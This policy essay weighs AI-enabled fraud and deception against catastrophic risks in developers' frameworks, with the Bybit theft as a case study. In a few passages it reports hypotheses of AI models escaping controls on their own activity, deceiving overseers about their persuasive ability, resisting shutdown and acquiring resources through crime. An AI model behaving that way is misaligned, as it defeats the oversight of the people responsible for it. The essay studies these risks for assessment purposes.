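There are good reasons to put cyberattacks ahead of fraud. OpenAI worries that a model with strong hacking skills could get past the technical controls on its own activity, which would make every other risk harder to manage. Some computer attacks also spread from machine to machine. But neither reason rules out many small thefts adding up to a severe harm.

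The case for counting accumulated losses is therefore strong, but a rule that can block a release is poorly suited to them, particularly when gangs can switch to a model that anyone can download. A lower threshold that triggered monitoring and the publication of loss estimates would be more suitable. Google DeepMind already has a lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and says it may add them for other risks.

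### What happened at Bybit

The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, is the clearest evidence that deception can enable a billion-dollar loss. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft of about $1.5 billion, on or about 21 February 2025, to North Korean hackers known as TraderTraitor. The theft was a single incident by any ordinary standard.

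The attack started at Safe{Wallet}, a company whose service Bybit used to protect its funds by requiring several people to approve a transfer. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) summarises the preliminary findings of Safe{Wallet} and the security firm Mandiant. On 4 February, a Safe{Wallet} developer downloaded a project disguised as a stock-investment simulator, "likely via a social engineering attack". The project gave the hackers control of the developer's laptop. They then hijacked login sessions that were already open to get past multi-factor login, and later planted malicious code on the Safe{Wallet} website.

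Eleven governments track North Korea's evasion of UN sanctions through the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (2025). In October 2025, the team reported that the hackers had spear phished the developer, probably by posing as recruiters and presenting the malicious code as a job test. On 21 February, the altered website showed Bybit's staff what looked like a routine internal transfer. When they approved it, they gave the hackers control of the funds.

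The theft probably began with social engineering, but the first contact remains uncertain because the hackers erased their malware and the laptop's command history. The second deception, of Bybit's staff, relied on code that changed what they saw on the screen, so it needed no persuasive language.

None of these sources attributes any part of the theft to AI. The governments' report says that TraderTraitor had ChatGPT accounts and obtained accounts for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI tool, during 2025, but doesn't connect either to Bybit. The hackers may have used AI to polish their messages, but much of the work was breaking into cloud systems and rewriting a financial website, which a fluent recruiter's message doesn't help with.

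The Bybit theft therefore supports the claim that deception can lead to severe harm, but is weak evidence that AI adds much to it. It also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI should track such thefts. An elite state team apparently managed this one without needing AI, so it would fail OpenAI's "net new" test. The risk would be new if AI let a much less skilled group do the same.

The theft also shows why a typical case can be a poor guide to expected harm. The governments attribute 40 cryptocurrency thefts to North Korea between January 2024 and September 2025, worth $2.84 billion in total. The median theft was about $8 million, but the Bybit theft alone accounts for half the total. Multiplying the number of thefts by the median gives about $320 million, roughly a ninth of the actual losses. Estimates of losses from scams against individuals are less prone to this error because few people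 have millions to lose. The governments also say the money supports North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, so the harm may extend well beyond the exchange and its customers.

### Impersonated officials, bank runs and elections

Other severe scenarios also combine documented events with conjecture.

| Scenario | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Fake official or insider in a crisis | A fake recording during protests in Bolivia led the government to issue a denial | A fake order or warning causes mass deaths |
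| Bank run | Bybit's customers rushed to withdraw money after a real theft | AI-made rumours bring down a sound bank |
| Election manipulation | AI conversations shifted opinions in experiments | A covert AI campaign changes a national result |
| Deception that leads to an outage | North Korean hackers used spear phishing to get into Sony Pictures' network in 2014 | AI-run social engineering shuts down a power grid or hospitals |

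It is easiest to imagine serious harm from impersonating an official, because people in a crisis may act before they check. A false evacuation order could send a crowd into danger within minutes. Voice cloning is good enough to make such an order convincing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. It also notes that fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier to detect than text or audio alone, so a fake phone call may be more dangerous than the fake video address people usually imagine.

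But a human impressionist could also fake one call. AI would add more if it could place thousands of calls at once, in several languages, and then pose as a colleague when the recipients tried to confirm the order. A recipient who called back on a number they already had would still discover the fake, provided the line worked and someone had time to answer. Assessors should look for decisions that one person can make quickly, based on a voice, and that nobody can reverse. Military and emergency services may have few such decisions, but that depends on their procedures, which a test of the model can't measure.

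A bank run needs much less persuasion than an election campaign, because a false message doesn't have to convince most customers that the bank is insolvent. A customer who thinks a rumour is false may still withdraw money if she expects others to believe it, since even a sound bank can run short of cash if everyone withdraws at once. Deposit insurance weakens this motive for people whose savings it covers, and a central bank can lend the bank cash.

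Bybit had no central bank behind it. CoinDesk reported that customers withdrew more than $4 billion after the theft, and the exchange survived and covered their losses. This was a severe test because the bad news was true. But it is only one case, and an exchange with less money or slower communication might have failed.

A small effect might be enough to change an election result. If a candidate wins by 2,000 votes, 1,001 of the winner's supporters could reverse the result by switching sides. If, for illustration, a campaign changed the vote of 2% of the people it talked to, it would have to reach about 50,000 of those supporters. A large campaign could do that in a close race, but it would have to hold their attention and outweigh the other side's efforts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI manipulation is documented but not yet widespread, and only around 1% of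 the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That figure excludes fakes that nobody recognises.

A rule based on deaths and financial losses also works poorly for elections. Manipulation may put the wrong government in office for years, and money can't undo that. This is a good reason to assess election manipulation separately, as the EU's rules do, instead of trying to put a price on it.

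Attackers can cause outages without deceiving anyone, which limits how much more effective deception could add to the risk. WannaCry, the North Korean ransomware of 2017, infected more than 300,000 computers and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It spread between computers through a software flaw, without having to fool each victim. An assessor who wants to know whether AI makes outages more likely should look mainly at AI's hacking ability and treat social engineering as one of several ways to gain access.

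The claim that assessments leave out severe scenarios is therefore right about Anthropic's main policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which have no threshold for impersonating officials or starting a financial panic. These scenarios can deserve attention even if they are unlikely. The documented events show that several parts of them can happen, but whether a false message would lead to mass harm remains untested.

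### Persuasion that nobody wants to reverse

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a more radical objection when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. OpenAI's criteria cover harms that people feel at once or cannot remedy. Mowshowitz accepted the reasoning for this limit, since people can cope with some harms after they begin. But he argued that persuasion could become impossible to undo because the people who might undo it would have been persuaded not to. An AI that could persuade almost anyone might also convince people and other AI systems that it had no such ability.

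He thought OpenAI was treating persuasion as "mundane and reversible" and wrongly assuming it would stay that way. He wanted the company to track the risk long before it became dangerous, and doubted that society could cope with a system at the old framework's highest level.

One reply is that current systems are far from that level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in training computation makes a model about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. If a conversation now moves opinion by 12 points, reaching 50 would take about 21 such increases, which is far beyond anything developers could build. This extrapolation is crude because better training methods can improve a model without more computation. Studies have found that training a model on whether it convinced people makes it more persuasive.

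Outsiders can also step in to protect a victim. Someone caught in romance baiting may defend the fraudster to her bank, but the bank's staff haven't spent two months talking to him and can still intervene. This protection weakens if the persuasion comes from a chatbot that the victim, the bank's staff and the police all use. The danger then comes more from whoever controls a very popular system, or from the system itself, than from a gang that rents access to it.

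OpenAI could also reply that it studies part of this danger under a separate research category, "undermining safeguards", which covers models that deceive or otherwise work against the people and systems overseeing them. But OpenAI hasn't said how capable a model would have to be before this required a response.

Google DeepMind gives a different reason for limiting the burden of precautions against manipulation, which is that society can defend itself. The evidence for that is mixed at best. In one study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people correctly identified from 10.7% to 21.6%, so people still missed most of them. Labelling has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived. Bank controls and call-back checks are more likely to work,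 but they protect money more than beliefs.

Mowshowitz's objection is a good reason to keep testing for extreme persuasion, because a company that stops measuring may learn too late that a model has improved sharply. But it gives little reason to put more weight on today's scams, since helping a gang steal $40,000 from someone doesn't show that a model is close to persuading a government to leave it running.

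### Whether fraud gives early warning

Tracking fraud could still be useful to people who care only about larger catastrophes. Criminals attempt fraud constantly, each attempt takes few resources, and they soon know whether it worked. If AI agents become able to pursue a harmful goal for weeks without help, fraud seems a likely place to see it first.

AI-run fraud is also directly relevant to OpenAI's research category for autonomous replication, which covers a model that survives, resists shutdown, acquires resources and commits crimes that together cause severe harm. An agent that opened accounts, kept a victim's trust, collected the money and spent it on more computing would have shown several of those abilities. Even a small fraud of this kind would deserve an investigation.

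However, the warning might not appear. Trafficked workers in the scam compounds have cost less than full automation, so gangs may leave a capable system unused. Automation has also advanced further in intrusions than in fraud, in at least some respects. By November 2025, one developer had reported an attacker who used AI for 80% to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, while compound insiders still knew of no fully automated scam. Anyone waiting for fraud to be automated first would have missed that advance in intrusions.

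Fraud can give false alarms too. A scammer can fail with 999 people and make money from the thousandth, while someone growing a dangerous pathogen may have to get every step right. A small calculation shows how little a successful scam may reveal about biology. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that AI can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure at 20%. A fully automated scam then appears. The assessor would have expected such a scam 90% of the time if AI had the laboratory ability, and 60% of the time if it did not. The revised probability is

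(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%

The scam would be strong evidence only if it were unlikely when AI lacked the laboratory ability. Lowering its probability in that case from 60% to 10% would raise the result to 69%, but this is hard to justify because running a scam doesn't require laboratory skill.

AI seems to have contributed much more to the rise in phishing than to the rise in data theft, even though the two are often part of the same attack.

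Evidence about how people behave carries over better. Fraud cases could show how long criminals take to adopt a new ability, how many banned users move to another model, and how much safeguards discourage beginners. The same factors affect the risk from hacking and weapons, where there are fewer cases to learn from. Figures from fraud are better than guesses, though they won't necessarily transfer, since a terrorist may be more persistent than a scammer.

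When judging whether its safeguards are adequate, Google DeepMind may consider how often related misuse has happened and how severe it was. OpenAI also uses information gathered after release. These companies can fairly be criticized for publishing case studies of banned fraudsters without figures that would help other assessors, such as how many returned under another name, but not for ignoring evidence from misuse.

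### How two public bodies treat the risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons a section each. It doesn't rank them by expected harm, so the equal treatment doesn't imply that the risks are equal. It says that AI scams are well documented but that data on their frequency and severity remain limited. It also warns policymakers of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed. For fraud, better measurement could ease that dilemma fairly cheaply, because the crimes are already happening.

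Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts crime and influence in different categories. Its July 2025 post *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* appeared under the heading of societal resilience. The post states that criminal misuse "is already here", names social engineering and impersonation scams among the examples, and advertises jobs in a team devoted to it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists "human influence" beside cybersecurity, biology and chemistry as an area that the institute tests. The list doesn't include fraud, although AISI researchers have tested models on fraud elsewhere. The institute evidently takes both subjects seriously, but an assessor can't infer from this how much harm it expects from either.

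### Which assumptions reverse the ranking

Comparing expected losses requires a common unit. Dividing the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's compliance framework by its 50-death threshold gives $20 million per death. OpenAI didn't propose this as an exchange rate, and some people will reject any such rate, but it allows a rough comparison.

The guesses used earlier to interpret the FBI's figures imply that AI causes between $400 million and $4 billion in fraud losses a year. A third figure, $40 billion, is an invented allowance for unreported losses and losses in other countries. The table shows how often AI would have to cause an additional catastrophe for the expected cost of such catastrophes to equal that of AI-caused fraud.

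| Size of the catastrophe | If AI-caused fraud costs $400 million a year | If it costs $4 billion | If it costs $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths ($1 billion) | 2 every 5 years | 4 a year | 40 a year |
| 10,000 deaths ($200 billion) | 1 in 500 years | 1 in 50 years | 1 in 5 years |
| 1 million deaths ($20 trillion) | 1 in 50,000 years | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 500 years |

These are break-even points, not forecasts. Fraud easily outweighs incidents just above the 50-death threshold unless they happen very often. Assuming fraud costs $4 billion, a pandemic that kills a million people outweighs it only if AI adds more than about a 1-in-5,000 chance of one each year. Nobody can measure a probability that small with confidence. If the comparison also includes human extinction and counts the people who would never be born, almost any probability of extinction can outweigh fraud, so the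 ranking then depends on how far to trust tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

Other disagreements matter less. For example, some economists would count only part of a stolen sum as a loss to society, since the thief still has the money. Halving the cost of fraud for that reason would halve the break-even probability, but this is a small change compared with the hundredfold range in estimates of fraud.

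Severe deception scenarios could matter more. If there were a 1% chance each year that a false message would cause a $100 billion financial panic, that would add $1 billion to the expected annual cost of AI deception. A 0.1% chance would add $100 million. Such a panic would have to happen about once every 25 years to match $4 billion a year of ordinary fraud.

The ranking can also reverse when an assessor asks how much harm a decision would prevent. Suppose AI-caused fraud costs $4 billion a year, and AI adds a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of the million-death pandemic, for an expected cost of $2 billion a year, half that of fraud. Suppose also that a developer's safeguards would stop 10% of the fraud, because most gangs would switch to another model, and half of the added pandemic risk. The safeguards would then prevent $400 million of fraud and $1 billion of expected pandemic harm, so the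 developer should put the pandemic first. A bank regulator who could stop 30% of the fraud and none of the pandemic risk should work on fraud, even if the regulator and the developer agree on every number.
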